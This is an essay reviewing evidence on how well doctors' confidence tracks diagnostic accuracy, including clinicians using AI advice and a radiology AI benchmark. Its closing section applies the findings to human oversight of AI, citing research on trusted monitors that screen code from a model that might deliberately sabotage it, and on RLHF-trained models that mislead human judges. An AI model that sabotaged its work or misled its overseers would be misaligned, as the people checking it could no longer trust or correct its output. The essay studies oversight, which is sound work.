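| Reduced blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10 (1–4.4) | 70 (2–11) | 5 (0.43–2.5) |
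| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20 (0–1) | 80 (0–8.3) | 5 (0–0.11) |

For pneumonia, the mistake was almost entirely in the starting point. A test result changes the odds of disease according to

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result points to disease. For a positive chest X-ray, the panel put this ratio at 2.57. A practitioner who starts at 80% has odds of 4, which the X-ray raises to about 10.3, or a probability of 91%. The typical answer of 95% is close to that. Starting from 25–42%, the same X-ray leads to the correct 46–65%.

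The typical practitioner made two mistakes with the mammogram. The first was starting at 5%, which was about twenty times too high. From that starting point, the answer of 50% after a positive result was reasonable, since the correct figure is somewhere between 41% and 63%. The second was leaving the 5% unchanged after a negative result, which should have lowered it to about 1% or less. As with the patients who had a cough, practitioners seem to have given a normal result too little weight. On the exercise test, they gave a positive result far too much weight, raising their estimate from 10% to 70% when it should have risen to around 20%.

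Some of the "errors" may be disagreements about the right answer. The man in the urine case had smelly urine but no pain, so bacteria in his urine would not count as an infection under current definitions. A practitioner who calls any positive culture an infection is using an older definition rather than misjudging a probability. Morgan and colleagues also point out that many participants work in training hospitals, where serious disease is more common. Since the true probability of breast cancer before the test was at most 0.3%, almost any mistake would be an overestimate.

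### Overestimating disease is not the same as overconfidence

The practitioners in this survey estimated the probability of a disease the researchers named, rather than the probability that their own diagnosis was correct. A practitioner whose estimate is too high may be overconfident or underconfident in her own diagnosis, depending on whether she thinks the patient has that disease.

A practitioner who diagnoses pneumonia after a positive chest X-ray and is 95% sure will be right 46–65% of the time, and so is overconfident by 30 to 49 percentage points. After a positive mammogram, there is still a 91–97% chance that a woman does not have cancer. A practitioner who puts her chance of cancer at 50% is only 50% sure that she does not have it, and so is underconfident by 41 to 47 percentage points. After a negative mammogram, the practitioner is 95% sure that the woman does not have cancer,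 but could be more than 99.95% sure.

The survey therefore suggests that doctors overestimate the chance of disease, but it doesn't confirm that they are overconfident in their diagnoses. The estimates made in the pneumonia clinic suggest that doctors also overestimate disease in real patients. This doesn't happen everywhere, because in the breathlessness studies nearly half of the patients had heart failure, so a doctor who suspected it was often right.

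#### Can a high estimate be prudent?

A doctor may have good reason to treat a disease the patient probably doesn't have. If missing a pneumonia is nine times as harmful as giving unnecessary antibiotics, she should treat any patient whose probability of pneumonia is above 10%. By this rule, the 72.5% of practitioners who would have given antibiotics even after a negative X-ray were probably right, since the true probability was 10–19%. But they could have made the same decision with an accurate estimate of 15%, so the need for caution doesn't justify overestimating the probability.

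David Larson, who chaired the American College of Radiology's commission on quality and safety, defended the practitioners on different grounds in AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*. He argued that clinicians might overestimate a probability and then correct for it when deciding what to do. This is possible, because a doctor who doubles every probability but also requires twice the usual probability before she acts will treat the same patients as a colleague with accurate estimates.

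There is some evidence that doctors use such personal thresholds. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski reports that most physicians seemed to act as though a patient had pneumonia once they put its probability above a certain level, and that this level varied a good deal between physicians. But nobody has shown that the physicians with the most inflated estimates also had the highest thresholds.

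The survey did ask about treatment, although Larson said it hadn't. After a positive exercise test, 78% of practitioners said they would treat the patient for heart disease, although the probability of disease was no higher than 11%. For the positive urine culture, 71% said they would give antibiotics. Practitioners were answering a survey rather than treating real patients, but their answers give no sign that they corrected their estimates before choosing a treatment.

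### From paper to practice

Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on written cases. If practice resembles the simulation, written cases are easier than the same cases at the bedside, perhaps because the writer has already picked out the relevant facts. Accuracy on written cases would then be higher than accuracy on real cases of the same kind. Choosing difficult cases has the opposite effect, so there is no simple way to convert a score on written cases into a rate for real patients.

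Confidence fell along with accuracy, so the gap between them may not have changed much. But this is a single comparison, and it involved nurses rather than physicians, so it doesn't support broader conclusions.

Comparisons within one group of cases are more likely to hold for real patients than the size of any gap between confidence and accuracy. Judgments made with high certainty were more often correct among the breathless patients, and probably among the patients who had autopsies, as in most of the experiments. There were also treatable errors among the completely certain diagnoses, so confident mistakes happen with real patients as well as in vignettes. But there is no reason to expect the 58-point gap on Meyer's difficult vignettes in an ordinary clinic, where few patients are that hard to diagnose.

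The most troubling result from written cases is that doctors' confidence barely falls when the cases get harder. It is still unclear whether this also happens with real patients, because none of these studies sorted its patients by difficulty. The emergency physicians admitted doubt about nearly a third of their patients, which is a hopeful sign. But they knew that heart failure was the question, and a doctor with a misleading case usually doesn't know which disease to doubt.

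## Can feedback, reflection or second opinions improve the match?

Feedback and structured reflection can make clinicians more accurate, but there is little evidence that either helps them recognise which of their diagnoses are wrong. Combining several independent opinions doesn't require clinicians to recognise their own errors. It improves accuracy on cases that most clinicians get right but reduces it on cases that mislead most of them.

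### Thirty chest X-rays

*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* describes an experiment with 125 Dutch medical students who were about to start their clinical internships. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, and 116 finished. Each student diagnosed 20 chest X-rays by choosing one of four abnormalities or "no abnormality", and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. After each X-ray, the 45 students in one group saw the image again without comment. Another 38 learned whether they had been right, and the remaining 42 learned the correct diagnosis and how to recognise it. All the students then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback. CT scans had confirmed the correct diagnosis for every X-ray.

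The table gives the results for the ten new X-rays, counting each point of confidence as ten percentage points.

| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Correct (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Gap (points) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 57 | +8 | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65 | 64 | −1 | 0.12 |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 68 | 64 | −4 | 0.19 |

Interns who got feedback were no longer overconfident on average, mainly because they had become better at reading X-rays. Their accuracy was 16 to 19 points higher than the accuracy of interns without feedback, while their confidence was only about 6 points higher. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether feedback improved how well the interns judged their own accuracy or just the accuracy itself. The interns read the new X-rays immediately after the practice ones, and both sets showed the same five diagnoses, so they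 had a good chance to use what they had learned.

The researchers' main evidence for better calibration is the R² in the last column. As in the earlier study of Dutch and American residents, it measures how closely people's average confidence followed their average accuracy.

R² compares interns with one another, so it is a weak test of whether they knew which X-rays they had misread. It also doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, because it would stay the same if every intern added 20 points to every rating. With only about 40 interns in each group, the difference between R² values of 0.05 and 0.19 could easily be due to chance (a standard comparison of the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.3).

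The benefit appeared only on the easy X-rays, which all three reviewers who checked the images beforehand had diagnosed correctly. The interns got 65% of these right, with a mean confidence of 6.3 out of 10. R² was 0.06 without feedback, 0.11 for interns who learned whether they were right and 0.22 for those who also got an explanation. On the difficult X-rays, which one reviewer had missed, the interns got 40% right, with a mean confidence of 5.4. R² was 0.01 or 0.02 in all three groups.

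However, only two of the ten new X-rays were difficult, so an intern could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them. Judging by the spread of the scores, luck accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation between interns on the difficult X-rays and two-fifths on the eight easy ones. Even if the interns had known their own ability perfectly, R² would have been only about 0.25 on the difficult X-rays, compared with about 0.6 on the easy ones. The experiment therefore can't show that feedback fails on difficult cases.

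### Feedback on harder cases

*The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy* (Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues, 2018), an earlier experiment, also found a benefit on easy cases. Medical students and specialists diagnosed three cases, and some of them then saw the correct diagnoses. This group was better calibrated on three new cases without feedback.

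Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, suggest an explanation for this. Nearly all the diagnoses in Nederhand's experiment were correct, so participants who noticed how well they were doing could have become better calibrated by giving high ratings to everything, without judging each new case separately.

Kuhn's team tested whether feedback would also help with harder cases by giving 12 written cases to 69 first-year residents in general practice. The cases included scarlet fever, multiple sclerosis and heart failure. The residents rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 9. After each case, 34 of them saw the correct diagnosis next to their own and had to compare the two. The other 35 went straight to the next case.

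| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42 | 43 |
| Mean confidence in right diagnoses (1–9) | 6.49 | 5.90 |
| Mean confidence in wrong diagnoses (1–9) | 5.30 | 5.11 |
| Difference | 1.19 | 0.79 |

Feedback did not significantly improve either of the team's measures of calibration. The residents who got feedback were slightly less overconfident on average, but they were 0.59 points less confident than the other group in their right diagnoses and only 0.19 points less confident in their wrong ones. If anything, their confidence had become a poorer guide to which diagnoses to check. This pattern may be due to chance, because Kuhn and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis and tested the differences for right and wrong diagnoses only separately, not against each other. The greater underconfidence about right diagnoses was statistically significant (p = 0.013).

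They suggest that seeing their mistakes made the residents more cautious about every case. They also suggest that the correct diagnosis alone may be too little information, because it doesn't tell a resident which warning signs to look for next time. The interns' experiment gives only weak support to this second idea, because explanations did not make the interns significantly more accurate than learning only whether they were right.

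Hearing about other doctors' mistakes doesn't seem to lower confidence either. In *Using clinical cases with diagnostic errors and malpractice claims*, 88 general practice residents and supervisors were taught with neutral cases, cases with a diagnostic error or cases with a malpractice claim. When they later diagnosed new cases, average confidence was about 55% in all three groups. Accuracy ranged from 39% to 47%, and the groups didn't differ significantly.

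### Listing the evidence for and against

In deliberate reflection, clinicians look for evidence against their own diagnosis. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, 61 final-year medical students in Brazil saw 12 photographs of skin conditions. They had 30 seconds to diagnose each one and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

For the next three and a half minutes, the 33 students in the reflection group listed the visible features for and against their diagnosis. They also named two alternative diagnoses and listed the evidence for and against each. The other 28 students searched for medical terms in a crossword. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating.

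The reflection group got 49.7% of the final diagnoses right and the crossword group 38.4%. About half of this 11-point difference existed before anyone reflected, since the groups got 46.0% and 40.5% of their first diagnoses right, respectively. The reflection group then gained 3.8 points, or roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every two students, while the crossword group lost 2.1 points. The difference between these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

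Reflection did not clearly improve calibration. The reflection group was overconfident by 15 points and the crossword group by 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results by difficulty are even less encouraging.

| Photographs | Group | Correct (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six easier | Crossword | 60.1 | 65.9 | +6 |
| Six easier | Reflection | 76.8 | 69.2 | −8 |
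| Six more difficult | Crossword | 16.7 | 51.8 | +35 |
| Six more difficult | Reflection | 22.7 | 59.3 | +37 |

On the easier photographs, the reflection group was slightly underconfident and the crossword group slightly overconfident, so reflection brought confidence no closer to accuracy. Both groups were extremely overconfident on the difficult photographs. Accuracy was lower on these than on the easier ones, but confidence fell only about a third as much as accuracy in the crossword group and less than a fifth as much in the reflection group, so reflection evidently did not make the students more sensitive to difficulty.

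The researchers suggest that students need to know a disease before they can benefit from reflecting on it, which is in line with Kruger and Dunning's explanation. A student who doesn't know the disease may even find several features that support her wrong diagnosis.

With only 61 students, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in calibration. The researchers also assigned whole groups of students to each condition in turn instead of randomising individuals, and they used the students' own scores to sort the photographs into easier and harder ones. Experienced doctors, who know more diseases, might gain more from the method.

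### Looking again

Simply taking a second look seems to help less. The crossword students could change every diagnosis, but became slightly less accurate. More time didn't make Yang's nurses more accurate either.

A checklist did not help in *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, in which 14 people interpreted X-rays of bones and joints with the help of AI, then went through a checklist and could change their answers. Accuracy fell for three of them and rose for none. Average accuracy dropped from 73% to 67%, while average confidence barely changed, from 67% to 68%. The three who abandoned correct answers did become less confident. But judging by the scores, each person read only five X-ray examinations, which is far too few to show whether checklists help in general.

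Telling people to be careful doesn't appear to be enough. The reflection paper cites an older review by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who concluded that warnings, rewards and clear instructions did little to reduce overconfidence.

### Adding more readers

A second opinion can correct a mistake the first doctor never suspected, provided she gets one for every patient and not only when she feels unsure. The simplest way to combine several opinions is to take the diagnosis most doctors give. Another is to take the most confident doctor's diagnosis. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues applied both rules to more than 20,000 existing diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors.

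Combining several radiologists' readings can make mammogram screening more accurate. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists in randomly chosen groups. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76% of the women with cancer and 34% of those without it. Groups of five could recall 86% of the women with cancer without recalling more healthy women, or recall only 23% of healthy women and still find as many cancers as one radiologist. The groups did better than their own best member, and the gains levelled off at about nine readers.

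Results for skin lesions are similar. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer* reports that three independent opinions were enough to outperform the best individual, and that going beyond about ten added little.

Pooling also works when doctors are free to name any disease. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes a method that ranks diagnoses by total points, giving one point to the first diagnosis on each person's list, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the next, and so on. Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses* reports that, across 1,333 cases, individuals were 46% accurate and groups of ten were 76% accurate.

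### When most readers are wrong

Suppose three radiologists read an image independently, and each has the same chance *P* of being right. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

*P*³ + 3 × *P*² × (1 − *P*)

The radiologist in the earlier example of the self-consistency model was right 78% of the time on kind cases and 22% of the time on wicked ones. If three such radiologists read a kind case, all three will be right 48% of the time and exactly two 40% of the time, so the majority will be right 88% of the time. On a wicked case, the majority will be right only 12% of the time. The table also shows the result of following the most confident of the three, choosing at random if there is a tie.

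| Cases | One reader right (%) | Majority right (%) | Most confident reader right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Wicked | 22 | 12 | 13 |
| Four kind cases for every wicked one | 67 | 73 | 72 |

Pooling radiologists' opinions raises accuracy overall because the majority is right in most cases, but when the majority is wrong, a patient would be better off seeing one radiologist. Choosing the most confident reader doesn't avoid this problem. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) tested this approach by pairing people who had answered separately and taking the more confident person's answer each time. This improved accuracy in general, but on questions that most participants got wrong, it led to worse decisions than the better member of the pair had made alone. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) reports the same reversal.

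Diagnoses by general practitioners (GPs) show the danger. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, simulated groups of three to nine GPs using two sets of existing diagnoses. One set came from 260 of the GPs in the trial of early and late lists by Kostopoulou's team, and the other came from 30 GPs who interviewed actors playing 12 patients.

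Taking the most common diagnosis raised accuracy in eight of the nine simulated cases from the trial. Among GPs who saw the actors without computer help, it lowered accuracy in five of the 12 cases. The actors' cases were harder, with individual GPs right 48% of the time compared with 63% in the trial. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the right one can win without a majority, as long as more doctors choose it than choose any single wrong one. Pooling is therefore safer when doctors make many different mistakes than when they all make the same one.

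Radiologists evidently tend to miss the same cancers and suspect cancer in the same healthy women, which limits the gains from combining their opinions on mammograms too. If the radiologists in Wolf's study had made independent errors, a majority vote of five would have recalled about 91% of the women with cancer and only 21% of the healthy women. The real groups could find 86% of the cancers or reduce the false-positive rate to 23%, but not both at once.

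Groups of radiologists can catch some of the cancers that most of their members miss by requiring fewer votes for a recall. If each of five radiologists has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle cancer, a majority vote would recall the woman only 32% of the time, but a rule requiring at least two votes would recall her 66% of the time. If each radiologist recalls 10% of healthy women, the same rule would recall about 8% of them. Wolf and colleagues call this a quorum rule. It works if the required share of votes lies between the readers' average rate of recalling women with cancer and their average rate of recalling healthy women. A healthy woman whose mammogram looks suspicious to most radiologists would still be recalled under a lower threshold.

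### Whose opinion should count most?

In the example with three radiologists, following the most confident one is almost as good as following the majority. Some real data also support using confidence. *The Wisdom of the Confident Crowd in Medical Image Decision-making* (Hasan and Trueblood, 2022) tested medical professionals on classifying images of cells as cancerous or not. They were right 72.4% of the time on average, and taking the most confident person's answer raised this to 78.5%. *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2017) tested 285 medical students on diagnosing six simulated emergency patients. Following the most common diagnosis improved accuracy, and so did following the most confident or the most senior student.

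Confidence was much less useful among Blanchard's GPs. Those in the trial rated their confidence from 1 to 8, and each extra point went with about 23% higher odds of a correct diagnosis, but following the most confident GP brought only small gains. With the actors, confidence had no association with accuracy, and following the most confident GP didn't help. In every comparison, the most common diagnosis was at least as good a choice as the diagnosis of the most confident or most senior GP.

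One reason may be that, unlike the three imaginary radiologists, some real doctors habitually rate their confidence higher than others do. The majority rule avoids this problem because it counts every vote equally.

Equal votes cause a different problem when some doctors are much more accurate than others. Kurvers and colleagues found that a group could outperform its best member only if the members were about equally accurate. Three readers who are each right 70% of the time have a majority that is right 78% of the time. If one is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best reader alone.

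Giving better readers more influence solves this in principle. Wolf's team weighted each radiologist's vote by log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is that radiologist's accuracy on earlier images. A reader who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4, so the two weaker readers can't outvote the strong one. In their mammogram data, weighted voting was slightly more accurate than a quorum with equal votes. Hasan et al. (2024) found that the best way to pool opinions on skin lesions was to select the top performers and weight their votes by measured accuracy. Both methods require a record of how often each doctor has been right, which many hospitals don't have.

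Extra opinions also take time and money. Wolf and colleagues suggest starting with two independent readers and bringing in a larger group only when they disagree. That would save a lot of work, but wicked cases would be no more likely than kind ones to reach the larger group. In the example, two radiologists disagree on 34% of each. When the first makes a mistake, the second contradicts her 78% of the time on kind cases but only 22% of the time on wicked ones, so most of her mistakes on wicked cases go through with both radiologists in agreement.

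## What happens when clinicians work with AI, and what follows for experts who oversee it?

Clinicians who get advice from AI usually become more confident, and often more accurate too. It is less clear whether they also become surer of their wrong answers, because recent experiments rarely report confidence separately for right and wrong ones. The best evidence comes from a trial with medical students. After they used a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), their confidence no longer showed which of their diagnoses were correct. Plans that rely on human experts to supervise AI could face the same problem, although overseers may have some advantages that doctors lack.

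### Medical students and a language model

Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, randomly split 68 students at Marburg University in Germany into two equal groups. Each student diagnosed three written cases and rated their confidence in the main diagnosis from 0 to 10. One group could use any book or website, but no language model. The other group first did the same. They then entered each case into ChatGPT-4o, read its five suggested diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a short explanation, and answered again.

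After the second group used the model, their confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 and their accuracy from about 46% to 77.5%, compared with 32.4% accuracy in the group without the model. If we read the ratings as percentages, these students were overconfident by 6 points before they used the model and underconfident by 7 points afterwards, so on average their confidence was justified.

But their discrimination seems to have disappeared. Before they used the model, each extra point of confidence went with about 58% higher odds of a correct diagnosis. Afterwards, it went with 3% higher odds, which could easily be due to chance. The students had become more like Dr A in the invented example, whose average confidence was about right but didn't help her find her mistakes.

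Roemer and colleagues don't report the students' confidence in their wrong answers, but it probably rose. The students still got 23 of their 102 answers wrong. If their confidence in those had averaged 5.2, their confidence in the right ones would have averaged about 7.5, and a difference of more than two points should have shown up as an association between confidence and accuracy. With only 23 wrong answers, the estimate of that association is rough, and the plausible range still includes a moderate one.

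Sixteen of the 23 errors came from one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The model rarely listed this diagnosis first and usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins in childhood. After students used the model, the number who chose the juvenile disease rose from one to 13, and the number with the correct diagnosis fell from 25 to 18. Two students asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct diagnosis.

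The AI made this patient's fairly easy case misleading, and many students made the same mistake as a result. A second opinion from another student using the same model would often have repeated it.

### Mammograms read twice

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) tested ten radiology residents in Romania on 112 mammography examinations. For each breast, the residents chose a category from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (highly suspicious) and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the same images again, along with an AI program's output and their own earlier answers.

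The residents changed their classification in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 16.7% of readings and fell in 2.6%. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, but exact agreement with two breast specialists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%.

No group read the images twice without AI, so a second look alone may account for some of the added confidence. But the reasons the residents gave suggest that the AI contributed. In 325 readings, they changed their confidence but not their classification. In 83% of these, they said that they trusted the AI over their first judgment, and in only 5.5% that it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. The program had also analysed only the two-dimensional images, while the residents could see three-dimensional ones as well, so its "no findings" results deserved less trust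 than they might have seemed to.

Cîrlig and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong readings, so we can't tell whether the residents became surer of their wrong ones. After the residents saw the AI output, 81.3% of readings were confident and 47.6% matched the specialists', so at least 34% must have been confident and different from the specialists'. Before, that share could have been anywhere from 23% to 53%, so it could have risen or fallen. Most of the differences were small, since 90% of the final readings were within one category of the specialists'.

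The AI did help where it mattered most, in identifying breasts that might need a biopsy. Doctors start to consider a biopsy at roughly category 4. Of the breasts that the specialists had placed in category 4 or above, the residents placed 82.3% there too, up from 72.0%, without flagging noticeably more of the other breasts. But 80 of their 216 changed classifications moved away from the specialists' opinion.

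The residents mostly changed their minds when they were already unsure. They altered their classification or confidence in 77% of the readings with the lowest initial confidence and 5% of those with the highest. This is sensible if the confident readings are the accurate ones, but AI advice seldom changed a reading that a resident was sure of, including any that were wrong.

### Right advice that doctors did not take

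In a kidney-disease trial, physicians resisted bad AI advice much better than students did, but they also ignored a lot of good advice. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult written cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists in France. Participants could list up to three diagnoses. Just over half saw suggestions from GPT-5 after answering and could then revise their answers.

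The table compares the three experiments. In the kidney trial it compares separate groups, and in the others the same people before and after.

| Clinicians | Confidence without AI | Confidence with AI | Correct without AI (%) | Correct with AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students, joint diseases | 5.2 of 10 | 7.0 of 10 | about 46 | 77.5 |
| Radiology residents, mammograms | 3.95 of 5 | 4.16 of 5 | 46.6 | 47.6 |
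| Physicians, kidney diseases | 6 of 10 (median) | 7 of 10 (median) | 37.2 | 57.5 |

Bentegeac and colleagues also don't report how confidence changed on wrong answers. With AI, the physicians got 42.5% of the answers wrong and gave at most a quarter of all their answers a confidence below 6, so they must have rated at least two-fifths of their wrong answers 6 or higher. They may have been just as sure of those mistakes without the AI.

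GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than the physicians who saw its suggestions. In 178 answers, the physician started with a wrong diagnosis and GPT-5 suggested the right one. The physicians corrected 85 of these answers but left the other 93 (52%) wrong because they did not recognise GPT-5's diagnosis as better than their own.

Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. But the 69 appear to include all the initially correct answers, even those GPT-5 agreed with, so physicians with a correct answer must have faced a wrong suggestion far fewer than 69 times. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that they resist bad advice than the figure suggests.

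### Persuasive explanations

A physician who doubts an AI's suggestion can read its explanation. This helps if right answers tend to come with better explanations, but a language model can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital tested this with ten readers and 100 chest cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. The readers received some of their advice from GPT-5, which used radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. The rest came from the older GPT-4o, which used the images and was right 27% of the time.

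Better explanations made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). For a 50-year-old woman with a lump in the chest wall, the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and supported it with a detailed description of the scan. Four of five readers accepted this answer, but the correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lung. In another case, three of five readers initially missed a fungal infection called mucormycosis, and all five chose it after reading the model's correct explanation.

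The self-consistency model would predict both results, because an explanation gives the reader several considerations that all favour one answer.

Readers handled the advice better when the model was confident (odds ratio 3.82). Song's team suggests that model confidence goes with correct decisions, but this might be largely because a confident model is more often right, so that even a reader who accepted everything would do well. Expertise protected better against wrong advice, roughly halving the odds of accepting it (odds ratio 0.54), while the reader's own confidence lowered them by a fifth (0.80). Still, ten readers are a small sample for drawing conclusions about experts.

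The format of an explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, randomly assigning them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

| Advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI (points) | Model's first answer right (of 20 cases) | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis (%) |
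|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 | 15 | 25–31 |
| Five possible diagnoses, briefly justified | +2.5 | 13 | 63–80 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 | 16 | 30 |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps radiologists notice a model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation.

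Part of the advantage came from the model itself, which was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer's team looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Accuracy was 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the bare diagnosis. The model made only four errors in the step-by-step format, so the 30% depends on very few cases. Some radiologists may have reached the same wrong diagnosis without the model.

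### An examination that allows "I don't know"

The RadLE 2.0 benchmark, developed by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests whether AI models can recognise the limits of their own knowledge. According to The Decoder, the 16 models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758 points, compared with the radiologists' 988.7.

With 2,000 points at stake over 200 cases, each fully confident answer gains or loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that answered every case with full confidence and got 120 right would gain 1,200 points and lose 800, for a total of 400. If it had instead answered "I don't know" in 40 of the 80 cases it got wrong, it would have lost only 400 and scored 800, more than any model in the test, with the same number of correct diagnoses.

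The scoring rewards silence better than it rewards honest confidence ratings. If *p* is the chance of being right and *c* is the number of points at stake, the expected score is

*c* × *p* − *c* × (1 − *p*) = *c* × (2*p* − 1)

A radiologist earns the most points on average by staking all ten whenever *p* is above 50% and saying "I don't know" whenever it is below. If she is 60% sure and honestly gives a middling rating, she can expect fewer points than an equally sure colleague who claims full confidence. The Brier score avoids this problem because reporting one's true probability gives the best expected result.

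Radiologists may know their limits better than the models do, but a small difference in accuracy could explain much of their lead of about 231 points. Changing a confident right answer into a confident wrong one lowers the score by 20 points, so the lead equals only about 12 cases. The results for the models are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed the most cases correctly but did not have the highest score, and a third model, Muse Spark 1.1, was best at handing uncertain cases to a human. Many of the open models and those built for medicine tried to answer nearly everything and were often confidently wrong.

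Results like these go out of date quickly. The first version of the test, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025), gave models and radiologists 50 difficult cases. The lab's update, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), reports scores of 83% for radiologists, 45% for trainees and 30% for the best earlier model. Two months after the first results, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its website and averaged 57% in three further runs. Companies have also released stronger models since RadLE 2.0, and the lab plans to keep adding new ones.

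### From doctors to the people who oversee AI

Companies and governments may one day rely on AI systems for more research, programming and advice than people can check in full. Human overseers would then have to decide what to examine closely, and one natural plan is for them to look harder at whatever seems doubtful. The medical evidence suggests an argument against relying on this plan:

1. Overseers will accept most of an AI's work after a quick look and send the doubtful cases for further checking.
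2. This catches errors only if overseers feel more doubt about work that is wrong.
3. Among clinicians, doubt follows error only weakly, and it rises too little on hard cases.
4. Overseers of AI are like clinicians in the ways that matter here.
5. Therefore, such checking will miss many errors, especially in the hardest work.

AI safety researchers have proposed plans that resemble the first premise, although the doubt can come from a model instead of a person. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues studied how to use a capable model that might deliberately sabotage its work. In one method, a weaker but trusted model rates how suspicious each piece of code looks, and people use their limited time to review the most suspicious pieces.

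In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge a model's answers within a few minutes. Training the model on human approval made its answers more convincing but not more often correct, and people accepted more of the wrong ones. If developers train AI systems to please the people who check them, overseers' doubt could become less useful over time, even if the overseers don't change.

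#### How much would weak doubt catch?

Friedman's faculty internists doubted 74% of their wrong diagnoses and 46% of their right ones. Suppose overseers judge AI work equally well, and 50 of 1,000 pieces contain a serious error. They would doubt 37 of the 50 bad pieces and 437 of the 950 good ones, so they would send 474 pieces for further checking and miss 13 errors. A random selection of 474 pieces would include about 24 errors.

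So weak doubt is better than none, but most of the work it led people to check would be correct. A team that could do only 100 checks would miss far more than 13 errors unless the overseers could also identify their strongest doubts.

A recent Israeli study of X-rays seems to have found the same pattern as Meyer's experiment with internists. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Tzur Guetta, 2026), a Hebrew article on the news site ynet, reports that professionals got about 37% of the difficult images right while their confidence stayed very high. This evidence suggests that an overseer who asks for help only when their confidence falls below a fixed level would let through more errors as the work gets harder.

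But if an overseer checks the tenth of her hard cases that she doubts most, her overall level of confidence doesn't matter. She only needs to be less confident when she is wrong than when she is right. Friedman's cases were hard, and the faculty's doubts were still somewhat useful for spotting errors. The medical evidence is therefore a stronger argument against fixed confidence thresholds than against using doubt to rank cases.

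### Are overseers worse off than doctors?

In some ways, people who oversee AI will probably find it harder than doctors to know when to doubt. A radiologist has seen thousands of images and knows which cancers resemble harmless lumps. Someone who checks the work of a new AI system may never have seen its typical mistakes. Doctors also learn the outcome for at least some of their patients. An overseer who approves a long-term plan or a subtle piece of research may wait years to find out whether it was sound.

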